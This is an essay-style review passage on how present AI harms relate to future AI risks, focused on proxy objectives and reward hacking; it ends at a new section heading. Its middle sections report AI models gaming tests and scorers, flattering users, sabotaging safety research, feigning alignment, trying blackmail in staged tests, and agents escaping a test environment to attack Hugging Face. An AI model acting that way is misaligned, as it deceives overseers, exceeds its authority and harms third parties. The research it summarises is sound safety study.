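# Present AI Harms and Future AI Risks: Shared Causes, Shared Remedies and the Uses of Foresight

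## What is in dispute when present AI harms are set against future AI risks?

Researchers, companies and governments often treat the present harms and future risks of artificial intelligence (AI) as separate concerns. A present harm is damage that AI systems are already doing to identifiable people or institutions, such as discrimination, deception or loss of privacy. A future risk is damage that people expect from AI systems or uses that do not yet exist or are not yet widespread, such as catastrophic misuse or the loss of human control. For about a decade, people who work on AI have argued in public about which should come first and whether anyone has to choose between them.

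### Two sets of concerns, two research communities

One of the best-known present harms comes from American courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that widely used software for predicting whether defendants would reoffend wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk twice as often as white defendants. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, from the Trust & Technology Initiative at Cambridge, points to another harm, the breaches of patient data from a collaboration between DeepMind, an AI laboratory, and the Royal Free Hospital in the United Kingdom.

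One future risk is that a general-purpose model will help people make a chemical or biological weapon that they could not make otherwise. Another is loss of control, in which a system with very broad abilities pursues a goal that its makers did not intend, and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. These two risks and attacks on computer networks dominate the safety frameworks that companies publish for their frontier models (general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time). *Whose Safety?*, a 2026 paper by Silva and Serena Oduro, points out that most of these frameworks contain no threshold at which discrimination would oblige a company to act. It names Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks as the two exceptions.

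Two research communities have grown up, AI ethics around present harms and AI safety around future risks. AI ethics mainly studies fairness, accountability and the social effects of deployed systems. According to Silva and Oduro, it began with empirical work on discrimination in face analysis, health care and search, and it has its own conferences, including the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which compares the vocabulary and research problems of the two literatures, finds that labour conditions and the environment are also much more prominent in ethics papers than in safety papers. AI safety mainly studies how capable systems could fail, be misused or escape control. It developed largely outside universities, with its own terminology and overlapping sources of funding.

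To measure how far apart AI ethics and AI safety research are, Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total and overtook ethics papers. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 78 per cent of ethics papers, compared with 11 per cent of safety papers. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the models had to put every paper into exactly one class, so a paper on both subjects counted for only one of them.

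Some of the difference between AI safety and AI ethics is in terminology. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) pairs the ethics term "transparency" with the safety term "interpretability", since both deal with the difficulty of seeing why a model produced a given output. It also pairs "accountability" with "scalable oversight", since both deal with reliable human supervision of complex systems. It draws a deeper contrast between safety researchers, who treat the behaviour of AI as a problem of control, and ethics researchers, who treat it as a problem of justice.

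The names "AI ethics" and "AI safety" describe the two communities poorly. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, note that concern for people in the distant future is also an ethical position, so "ethics" cannot belong to one side. They add that if "safety" refers only to human extinction, it excludes the harm a biased policing system does to the person it singles out. Outsiders have taken the two terms for synonyms. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson admitted in 2022, shortly after joining OpenAI to work on safety, that he had done so until a few months earlier, and had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, retells the story and judges the quip exaggerated, but with more truth in it than one might wish.

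### How the dispute formed

The split is older than either name. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines would improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. When early predictions of human-level AI failed, most researchers turned to narrow systems for particular tasks, and talking about the far future began to harm a scientist's reputation. Two developments revived the subject in the 2010s. Deep learning, a method that trains large artificial neural networks on data, began to produce useful applications, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), which argued that machines far more intelligent than people could threaten human survival. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared such worries to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

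Ng complained that nobody could do useful work on so remote a problem. In June 2016 Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, made a different complaint in a New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She wrote that warnings of an existential threat had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, and that this distracted from problems that AI might already be making worse at work, at home and in the legal system. In a closing passage that Boing Boing reproduced, she added that the people who debated superintelligence most loudly were affluent white men, and that "for those who already face marginalization or bias, the threats are here". Four months later, *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016) repeated the charge in *Nature*.

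Crawford's article makes two separate claims. The first, the distraction claim, is that attention to future risks reduces attention to present harms. Evidence could in principle settle this claim, because it concerns amounts of attention, money and law. It remains current. In November 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026) reported it from the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick. Crawford's second claim is about who sets the agenda, and it would stand even if the distraction claim were false. A field could have ample money for both sets of concerns and still let a narrow group decide which damage counts as catastrophic.

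An answer came in October 2016 from Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) accepted that existing AI was nowhere near superintelligence and denied that the two concerns had to compete. He named three ways to address both at once:

- a change in the norms of the field, so that researchers aim at benefit to society instead of building more capable technology for its own sake;
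- technical research on making AI safer, on problems that occur in simple and in very advanced systems alike;
- public policy, and behind it better links between governments and computer scientists, who had less of a tradition of policy work than biotechnologists or nuclear engineers.

Two years later, Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". Presentists think attention should go to existing and near-term AI, while futurists think it should go to the potential for radically transformative AI in the long term. Baum found two motives among the futurists. Some want to build a general intelligence because it is the grand intellectual goal of the field. Others argue on ethical grounds that if all lives count equally, future lives count too, and there may be vastly more of them.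 Baum found it ironic that the same principle of equality leads some people to fight racial bias in sentencing and others to pass over it in favour of the far future.

Baum proposed replacing the division between presentists and futurists with one between "societalists", who want AI developed for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who want it developed for its own sake. Presentists and futurists who care about society would then be allies. He expected the norms and expertise that grew up around current AI to carry over as the technology advanced. He argued that where an activity serves both causes, the dispute over priorities has no practical consequence. That is sound for those activities, but Baum did not estimate how much of either agenda they cover, and someone still has to divide a budget among the rest.

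In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the divide a mistake and gave each side a reason to read the other's work. People concerned with the long term should follow current issues because the research directions, policies and collaborations that form now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. People concerned with the short term could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. Such organised work on what AI may do later is called foresight, and it includes forecasts, scenarios and tests for capabilities not yet seen in use. The first reason depends on present developments affecting future ones, while the second depends on foresight being useful for problems other than the one it was devised for.

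### Four dimensions in place of two labels

By 2020 the two sides were usually called "near-term" and "long-term". In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that each term bundles several things together, and they identified four dimensions in how other authors used the terms. "Capabilities" is whether an issue arises from current systems or from much more advanced ones. "Impacts" is whether the effects on society are immediate or much further ahead. "Certainty" is how well people understand the issue and how speculative it is, and "extremity" is how large the damage could be. Each is a matter of degree. The table places four issues on these dimensions. The placements are judgements, and Prunkl and Whittlestone warn that any such exercise depends on assumptions about open questions.

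| Issue | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial bias in scores for reoffending | Current | Immediate | High: documented in use | Grave for those affected, limited in scale |
| Lasting inequality caused by today's systems | Current | Decades or longer | Low to middling: the bias is documented, its permanence is not | Possibly very large |
| Fatal accidents in infrastructure that relies on machine learning | Current or somewhat better | The coming years | Middling | Large loss of life |
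| Loss of control over a system that outperforms people | Much more advanced | Disputed start, possibly permanent effects | Low, and in dispute | Up to human extinction |

Bias in scoring is "near-term" in every column, and loss of control is "long-term" in most. Lasting inequality is harder to classify, because today's technology causes it but it could outlive that technology by generations. A researcher who sorts issues by capability calls it near-term and asks only about its immediate effects, while one who looks for issues with advanced AI never comes across it. Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that the field would neglect such questions for this reason, and they gave the slow change in norms about personal data as another example. The Trust & Technology Initiative suggests that algorithmic bias, rising unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies could reinforce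 one another, which might make the inequality permanent.

MichaelA (2020) disputes the example in a commentary on the paper for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources. He sees no mechanism by which today's algorithms would produce such long-lasting injustice. He takes "very long-lasting" to mean at least centuries and perhaps millions of years, and says that if Prunkl and Whittlestone meant decades, theirs is not the issue that worries him. His objection is strong for anyone who ranks problems by their effect on the whole future of humanity. For most questions of law and policy, a few decades is a long time, and the example holds if somebody can show the mechanism at work, which neither the paper nor the Cambridge essay does.

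The dimensions also help clarify arguments in which people address different questions. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon, and concluded that it was no threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom's case had never depended on superintelligence arriving soon. Etzioni had argued about when advanced capabilities would arrive, but in Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, he and Bostrom disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem in the meantime.

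Researchers' beliefs and values shape which issues they choose. Extreme harms are usually speculative, and well-understood harms are usually smaller, so researchers have to trade certainty against scale. According to Bristow and colleagues, the main factual disagreement is about the probability of an AI that people cannot control. In their account, safety researchers generally think continued progress will make such an AI possible, while ethics researchers generally think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. They also find that the two groups' values differ, with safety research concerned for the greatest number of people, including future generations, and ethics research concerned for those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

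Many people hold some other combination of views. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an essay of October 2026, argues, as safety researchers do, that the world spends far too little on defence against catastrophes such as pandemics and large cyberattacks. It treats AI as amplifying existing dangers and argues that warnings of human extinction from AI are sincere but wrong. On the four dimensions, its concern is extreme damage from current capabilities, which neither "near-term" nor "long-term" describes.

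The case against the label "long-term" has become stronger since 2020. Häggström proposed abandoning it in 2024 because estimates of the time until AI reaches a critical level had shrunk from decades to, in many cases, less than ten years. His argument rests on forecasts, which may be wrong, but recent incidents support the same conclusion without relying on forecasts. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that within two months OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies disclosed several incidents in which their agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, used the internet without permission and took actions nobody had approved, including an attack on the software platform Hugging Face. An agent that acts outside its authorised limits has done a present harm to an identifiable institution, through the same kind of failure that safety researchers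 had discussed as a distant prospect, although none of these incidents amounts to a permanent loss of control. The label "near-term" is no more accurate, as Bristow and colleagues observe, because bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future.

### Four relations and how to test for them

Saying that present harms and future risks are connected settles little without an explanation of how. Baum's 2016 reply compares two cases. The first is a drone programmed to kill terrorists, which people want to spare civilians. The second is a superintelligent machine designed to work on the stock market, which people may in the long term want to stop from attacking humans. Baum regards both harms as side effects of a machine built for some other goal, and therefore as one open technical problem. Whether they are one problem depends on why each machine does the damage, and there are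 four possibilities.

A **shared cause** is a factor whose removal, with everything else unchanged, would reduce both a present harm and a future risk. In Baum's pair, the candidate is an objective that rewards success at the task and ignores every other effect. If engineers learned to write objectives that took those other effects into account, the trading machine would become less dangerous. The drone would also kill fewer civilians if it had been hitting its targets without regard to bystanders. But if it had been mistaking civilians for fighters because it recognised images badly, a better objective would save few of them, and the cause would not be shared.

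In a **causal chain**, present harms themselves make a later catastrophe more likely. The test is whether the catastrophe would be less likely if the harm had never happened. If no drone had ever killed a civilian, the trading machine would seem just as dangerous, unless something links the two. For example, armies and the public might have grown used to such deaths and relaxed the rules for autonomous machines in general. Anyone who claims a causal chain has to name the link and show that it holds. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) argues that unresolved near-term issues can make society more turbulent or lock in unhelpful ways of thinking about AI, and so leave people more vulnerable to advanced systems later. The paper presents this as a likely effect but does not measure it. If it is right, even someone who cares only about the far future has reason to work on certain present harms.

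A shared remedy is a measure that, if adopted, would reduce both present harms and future risks, whether or not they have the same cause. The case of interest is a **shared remedy without a shared cause**. Suppose the law required an independent body to examine every autonomous machine before use and allowed that body to refuse permission. The examiners might find the drone's poor image recognition and the trading machine's dangerous objective through the same trials, although the two faults are unrelated. A measure that protects civilians from drones but makes advanced systems harder to control is not a shared remedy, because it reduces a present harm while increasing a future risk.

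The remaining possibility is **mere resemblance**, where the same word fits both cases but no single change, whether removing a factor or adopting a measure, would reduce both. If only better training images would help the drone, and they did nothing for the trading machine, the two would share only the label "side effect". Widely used words make it easy to mistake resemblance for a closer connection. Bristow and colleagues complain that "misalignment" can be a euphemism for a biased decision about somebody's job or credit. It is also the standard word for a machine having goals hostile to humanity. Where two problems only resemble each other, money spent on one does nothing for the other, so the competition that Crawford described is possible.

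The tests seldom give a yes or no answer. A factor may account for most of a present harm but only a small part of a future risk, and the size of each share matters to anyone deciding where to spend. Better definitions also cannot solve the problem of missing direct evidence. Researchers can remove a factor from a system in use and measure what happens to the harm, but they cannot do this for a catastrophe that has not occurred. The half of each test that concerns future risk therefore rests on indirect evidence: experiments on current models, the history of other technologies, and argument. Stix and Maas saw that the two communities interpret this evidence differently. When a current system fails unexpectedly, one observer sees a small-scale demonstration of what a far more capable system would do, while another considers that an unwarranted extrapolation.

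## Do the same technical faults produce present harms and predicted future ones?

Whether a failure in a current system previews a larger one depends on its cause. The strongest candidate for a shared technical cause is the proxy objective, a measurable target that engineers train a system on in place of what they want. They use proxies because no computer can directly score "good care" or "sound advice", but it can score money spent, tests passed or approving clicks, which usually rise and fall with the real goal. Proxy objectives could therefore lead a hospital program to overlook sick patients and a far more capable machine to resist attempts to switch it off.

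### Why harder optimisation makes a proxy worse

Suppose a company trains a model to write software. An automatic checker runs ten tests on each program, and the model's reward is the number of tests passed. One test contains a mistake, so a program that solves the problem correctly passes only nine. A program that recognises the ten test inputs and prints the expected outputs passes all ten without solving the problem. If training covers only a few dozen attempts, this cheat may never turn up, and the best-scoring program will be one that solves the problem. Over millions of attempts the cheat will almost certainly turn up, and the model will learn to produce it routinely because training reinforces whatever scores highest. The checker has the same flaw in both cases, but the flaw has little effect on the result until training searches widely enough to find the cheat.

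Goodhart's law, a rule of thumb from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The machine learning version is reward hacking, where a system scores well on its training target in ways its designers did not intend. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that large models have changed the problem because they can reason about how people evaluate them, so engineers can no longer treat reward hacking as a set of separate bugs to fix one at a time.

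Predictions about advanced systems continue the same sequence. A more capable system searches a wider range of actions, including some outside the task, such as altering the checker, misleading the people who read the results, or preventing anyone from stopping the process before the score is recorded. These predictions don't assume malice, but they do assume that capability will grow faster than the quality of the proxies, which skeptics can reasonably doubt.

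Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tested the mechanism on tasks built for the purpose. Each task could be completed within its explicit rules, but the highest reward available by breaking them was greater than the highest available by following them. Shen trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on these tasks by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the ones that score well. In one task, the model had to repair software and publish evidence that the repair worked, and the reward depended on the published reports. Training brought the reported score close to its maximum, while the model did less actual repair work.

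A second task gave a different result. The model had to complete computing jobs using an outside service, up to an authorised allowance, and the reward counted the jobs it actually completed. Training led the model to complete more jobs, but also to exceed the allowance more often. The reward measured the work accurately but left out an important rule, as in Baum's stock-trading machine. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded rule-breaking, the model broke the rules for gain in 97.9 per cent of attempts on one task after 128 training updates.

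Shen also tried to remedy the problem by subtracting a fixed penalty λ from the reward whenever the model broke a rule. Obeying the rules becomes the best strategy only if λ > V<sub>s</sub> − V<sub>c</sub>, meaning that the penalty exceeds what the model can gain by cheating. On 32 unfamiliar tasks, a model trained with the penalty finished 89.1 per cent without a violation, compared with 53.1 per cent for a model trained on reward alone, and both models did all the real work. The penalty only partly removed habits that a model had already acquired. The problem could also grow with capability, since a system that discovers more profitable ways to cheat raises V<sub>s</sub> and may make an old penalty too small. The method also needs a reliable detector for every violation. Shen had one because the environments were artificial, but a hospital or a software company usually does not.

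### A hospital program and a flattering chatbot

In the United States, hospitals and insurers use commercial software to pick out patients with complex needs who would benefit from extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program of this type. The program predicted each patient's costs rather than illness, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. The program therefore gave Black patients scores that were too low for how sick they were. At any given score, they were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled disease.

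Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who received extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Programs of this kind affected millions of people. The bias was easy to miss because cost appeared to be an effective proxy for health by some of the usual measures of predictive accuracy.

The case only partly fits the mechanism. The program did not search for loopholes, and the gap between cost and need was in the data before training. Optimising the program harder would have made it forecast unequal spending more precisely. The direct repair is to predict illness instead of cost, but that would do nothing to keep an advanced system under control. If the two problems share a cause, it is the earlier habit of choosing a convenient target and then judging success by that target alone. A developer who compared every proxy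 with the real goal, especially for groups and situations where the two might diverge, would catch the hospital's error and some cases of reward hacking.

ChatGPT provided a closer match in April 2025, because here training did optimize for a proxy. OpenAI trained GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that scored each answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update released on 25 April added another signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. In OpenAI's early assessment, the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

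The new version of GPT‑4o flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It had missed the problem partly because it judged the model by the same measure it had trained the model to improve. Before the release, it tried the new version on a small number of users, and their clicks, preferences and patterns of use looked good. The standard test results were also good, but none of the tests that governed release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the numbers.

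OpenAI's account is candid, but it is a company's explanation of its own mistake, and it does not isolate the cause. The update changed several things at once, including the use of the model's memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI does not report testing the update with only the click signal removed. The proxy explanation is plausible, and the company had good reason to act on it, but the account is weaker evidence for it than such a test would be.

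### From cheating on a task to wider misbehaviour

Flattery and faked tests are closely related to the training target that produced them. The larger fear is that a system trained on a faulty target will become dangerous in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues reported the first striking evidence of this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), later published in *Nature*. They took language models that had already been through safety training and trained them further on examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and gives no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result: the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Their accuracy on a standard test of truthfulness fell to 47.4 per cent.

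The original study found no wider misbehaviour in models trained on a comparison version of the data, in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. So the code alone apparently did not cause the misbehaviour, which also depended on the kind of assistant implied by supplying such code unasked. The experiment shows that narrow misconduct can spread. But Betley and colleagues supplied the bad examples deliberately, so it remains unclear whether an ordinary faulty reward would start the same process.

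In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train a model in coding environments that it could exploit, and made sure that it knew about the exploits. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims, though no one had trained it to do these things. If the result is general, the same fault in a reward produces both the cheating that is a nuisance to programmers today and the behaviour that safety researchers expect from dangerous systems.

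An independent team has since reproduced the central finding on an open model. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.3-70B 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying in the expected outputs, and the instructions hinted at both. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost every time by the end of training. Jose and Stastny then tested the models in simulated scenarios. In one, a model could use blackmail to block a system that would detect its misbehaviour, and in another it could frame a human colleague for a securities violation to gain influence. Misalignment rose as cheating became more frequent, but it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

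As a control, they trained the model on the same problems with the loopholes closed. Removing this one factor stopped the cheating and kept the wider misbehaviour low, which comes close to a direct test for a shared cause. However, the wider misbehaviour occurred in staged scenarios that other AI models graded, and blackmail in a simulated office is far less serious than a catastrophe.

The same study shows that a shared cause does not guarantee a shared remedy. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found this the most reliable of the methods they tried. Llama still cheated when trained this way, but its misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had never learned to cheat. That is a considerable success for someone worried about sabotage, but a customer who wanted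 working software still gets a program that fakes its tests.

Jose and Stastny also tried to get the same protection in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model endorsed this view even under hostile questioning. Reinforcement learning then made it more misaligned than the models trained without the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on the combined measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A developer who relied on the model's stated opinions would have expected it to be less misaligned than the others.

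A small amount of contamination may be enough to start the process. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) measured cheating exactly by comparing a model's score with whether its mathematics was correct. Models learned to cheat when 1 per cent of the worked examples in an early stage of training contained cheating. Later reinforcement learning amplified the cheating and spread it to other kinds of task. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, so unnoticed cheating could pass from one generation to the next.

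Misalignment does not always spread beyond the behavior a model was trained on. Some open models have learned to cheat across a wide range of programming tasks and shown almost no misalignment elsewhere, perhaps because they acquired separate tricks rather than a general disposition. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation. Even where misalignment spreads, it does so unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained several models on narrow sets of bad advice and found that some questions drew far more harmful answers than others. In most cases, the better a model had learned the narrow material, the more misaligned it was in general, and changing the training schedule did not produce a model that learned the material without becoming misaligned.

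Zhang and colleagues also trained models on real answers about chemistry from an online forum. The answers that readers had voted down caused more misalignment, but the answers with the most votes caused some too, which bad examples cannot explain. This result fits a simpler account, catastrophic forgetting, in which any new training can overwrite part of the earlier safety training. To the extent that forgetting is responsible, the shared cause of present and future problems is fragile safety training, and better proxies would help less than the reward-hacking experiments suggest.

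Developers normally respond to bad behaviour with more safety training. Much of this training is based on human ratings of answers, a method that researchers developed partly with more advanced systems in mind. After MacDiarmid and colleagues applied such training to their misaligned model, it behaved well in some settings but still behaved badly in others, which they call "contextual-dependent misalignment". To investigate how this happens, Dubiński and colleagues later trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and examples of helpful and honest conversation. They then asked the standard test questions both plainly and with an added instruction to format the answer like code, which resembled the insecure examples.

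| Model | Plain question, any mixture up to 90% insecure code | Code-like format, 20% insecure code | Code-like format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Under 0.4% misaligned answers | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% misaligned answers | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Adding the good examples afterwards did not solve the problem either. Models trained on 10,000 of them after the insecure code could pass the standard test and still misbehave when a question looked like programming. Subject matter can trigger misbehaviour just as formatting does. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes. The model always answered "I feel bored on a road trip" harmlessly, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. Inoculation also left some misalignment that prompts similar to the inoculating instruction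 could bring out.

Safety training is done mostly in conversation, while the most serious risks come from agents that carry out long tasks with tools. *ClawSafety* (2026) proposes that safety learned in chat does not fully transfer to agents, and cites earlier work in which the balance between safety and helpfulness differed between the two settings. If this holds generally, ordinary safety training can reduce the present harm that chatbot users would notice while leaving the future risk from agents almost unchanged.

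### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, with some normal safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that agents running on the models escaped the test environment and compromised parts of the company's research systems and of the Hugging Face platform. Most of the activity came from a research model the company had not intended to release.

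The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks. In each, an agent had to exploit a given software flaw and prove it by retrieving hidden data. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. An agent's chance of joining in could rise with the difficulty of its task and the amount of reasoning it was allowed. An agent could pass an impossible task only by cheating.

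OpenAI invited outside investigators to examine the agents' actions and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. In their reasoning about why they joined, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned task.

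OpenAI's report says the agents were looking for the solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the correct hidden data without solving their tasks. But they assumed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by the wrong route, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer or alter the record. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to defeat.

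Both accounts describe reward hacking, but they resemble different predictions. Copying an answer key is an ordinary shortcut, whereas interfering with the process that assigns the score is what safety researchers have long expected from a capable system trained to maximise a score. Wijk and colleagues' interpretation carries weight because they saw far more of the agents' reasoning than any other outsiders, but it has limits. They spent only six days on OpenAI's premises, their data left out some of the activity, and the roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Earlier, a Hugging Face employee who had helped to investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

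OpenAI traced the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward, which made similar conduct more likely. When the company reviewed its records, it found that such cheating had become more frequent during the training runs that produced the research model, as had attempts to probe the surrounding systems for tools the agent was not meant to use. The report adds that developers often want an intelligent agent to take shortcuts, so it is hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from cheating during training.

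OpenAI connects the 2026 incident to its work a decade earlier on faulty reward functions. In the best-known example from that work, a program playing a boat-racing game went in circles collecting bonus points instead of finishing the race. The 2026 incident followed the same pattern, but with far more capable systems and a real victim. It also fits the older prediction that a system with almost any goal will seek access and resources to achieve it. Other features fit the predictions less well. The agents stated their intentions openly in their reasoning, OpenAI found little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automatic graders, and the activity declined as the agents' runs ended. Nothing in either report indicates that the agents had a lasting goal beyond a passing score.

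Several commentators attribute the incident to bad engineering. An essay in Breakthrough Journal, whose two writers disclaim any special expertise in AI, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It blames more ordinary causes, including impossible tasks, training that rewarded undetected cheating, virtually unlimited computing budgets, a poorly secured test environment and disabled safeguards. The essay argues that all the high-profile incidents occurred in tests designed to push models to their limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial products with reasonable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) supports the charge of poor management, reporting that the company had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and had failed to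 act on them. OpenAI's own follow-up experiments also support the essay's argument. In these experiments, the instructions and software that accompany OpenAI's commercial products could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task by a factor of more than a hundred.

The essay is persuasive about volition, but the proxy argument, that ordinary training on an imperfect target can produce such conduct, does not depend on volition. The essay's description of how rewarded cheating became a habit nearly restates that argument. The two readings differ on how easy the errors are to avoid. A more secure environment would have protected Hugging Face without changing the tendency to cheat, while removing the impossible tasks would have removed much of the occasion for cheating. OpenAI says that at the scale of its training it is difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved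 in the intended way, and if one of the best-funded laboratories cannot do this, similar errors will recur. The incident is therefore good evidence that proxy failures can grow from a nuisance into an attack on a third party, but much weaker evidence about deployed systems with their safeguards in place.

### Opacity and unfamiliar conditions

Two further technical faults could connect present and future problems. The first is opacity, which work on transparency and interpretability both try to reduce. OpenAI discovered how far cheating had spread in its training only when it reviewed past reasoning records after the attack. Someone refused a loan by an opaque program has a related difficulty on a smaller scale. But opacity mainly delays the discovery of faults with other causes, and reducing it helps only if someone acts on what they see. OpenAI knew its testers had doubts about the GPT-4o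 update but released it anyway. Some faults can also be found without looking inside a program. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the bias in the hospital program by comparing its scores with signs of patients' illness.

The second is a change in operating conditions. A system trained on one range of situations may behave unpredictably in another, as when a diagnostic program trained on one hospital's scanners misreads images from a different make. The models that Dubiński and colleagues studied behaved well in tests but badly when a cue was present, and OpenAI believes that the unplanned message board took its agents outside the conditions they had been trained for. The diagnostic program becomes less accurate in a new hospital, whereas an advanced system could remain fully competent but pursue the wrong target. Wider training and testing would reduce both kinds of failure to some extent,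 but a test that measures only loss of accuracy would not detect the pursuit of a wrong target.

### Harms without a faulty objective

Much present harm comes from systems that do what their owners want. A camera network that recognises faces accurately can let a government track its critics. The system's objective matches the government's goal, and a closer match would make the surveillance more effective and the harm worse. This resembles the future risk of misuse, in which a model helps someone build a weapon because they asked it to. In both cases the problem is whoever controls the system, and better proxy objectives would not remove it.

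Exploitative data labour has even less to do with the proxy mechanism. Some workers label training data for very low pay, and others read violent or abusive text for hours so that a filter can learn to recognise it. This work harms them while the system is being made, whether or not the system later works. Improving the proxy could even increase the burden, because a reward that reflects human judgement more faithfully usually requires more people to supply the judgements.

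Raji, Kumar and colleagues raised the opposite objection in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), that many deployed systems do not work. They argued that scholars, journalists and policymakers tend to accept vendors' claims and go straight to asking whether a system's purposes are ethical. They sorted the failures into four groups: tasks that no system could do, errors in design or construction, breakdowns after deployment when circumstances change, and advertised abilities that the product never had. If a welfare office buys a fraud detector that does not work, it will harm the people it wrongly accuses, and explaining that harm does not require a theory of optimisation.

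The objection matters because the two kinds of fault change differently as systems become more capable. Reward hacking tends to get worse, because more capable systems find more ways to satisfy a flawed target. A product that fails because it is too weak may improve with the next model, though one that attempts the impossible will not. Evidence that fraud detectors fail therefore gives little support to predictions about machines that pursue the wrong target too effectively, and someone who has spent years documenting failed products has good reason to be sceptical of those predictions. Both kinds of fault can also occur in a single case. The unsolvable ExploitGym tasks were a construction error of the kind Raji and colleagues describe. A weaker model would have failed them and stopped, but the agents were capable enough to look for another way to pass, and the error contributed to the attack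 on Hugging Face.

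## Do the same incentives and institutions produce both, and can present harms add up to a catastrophe?

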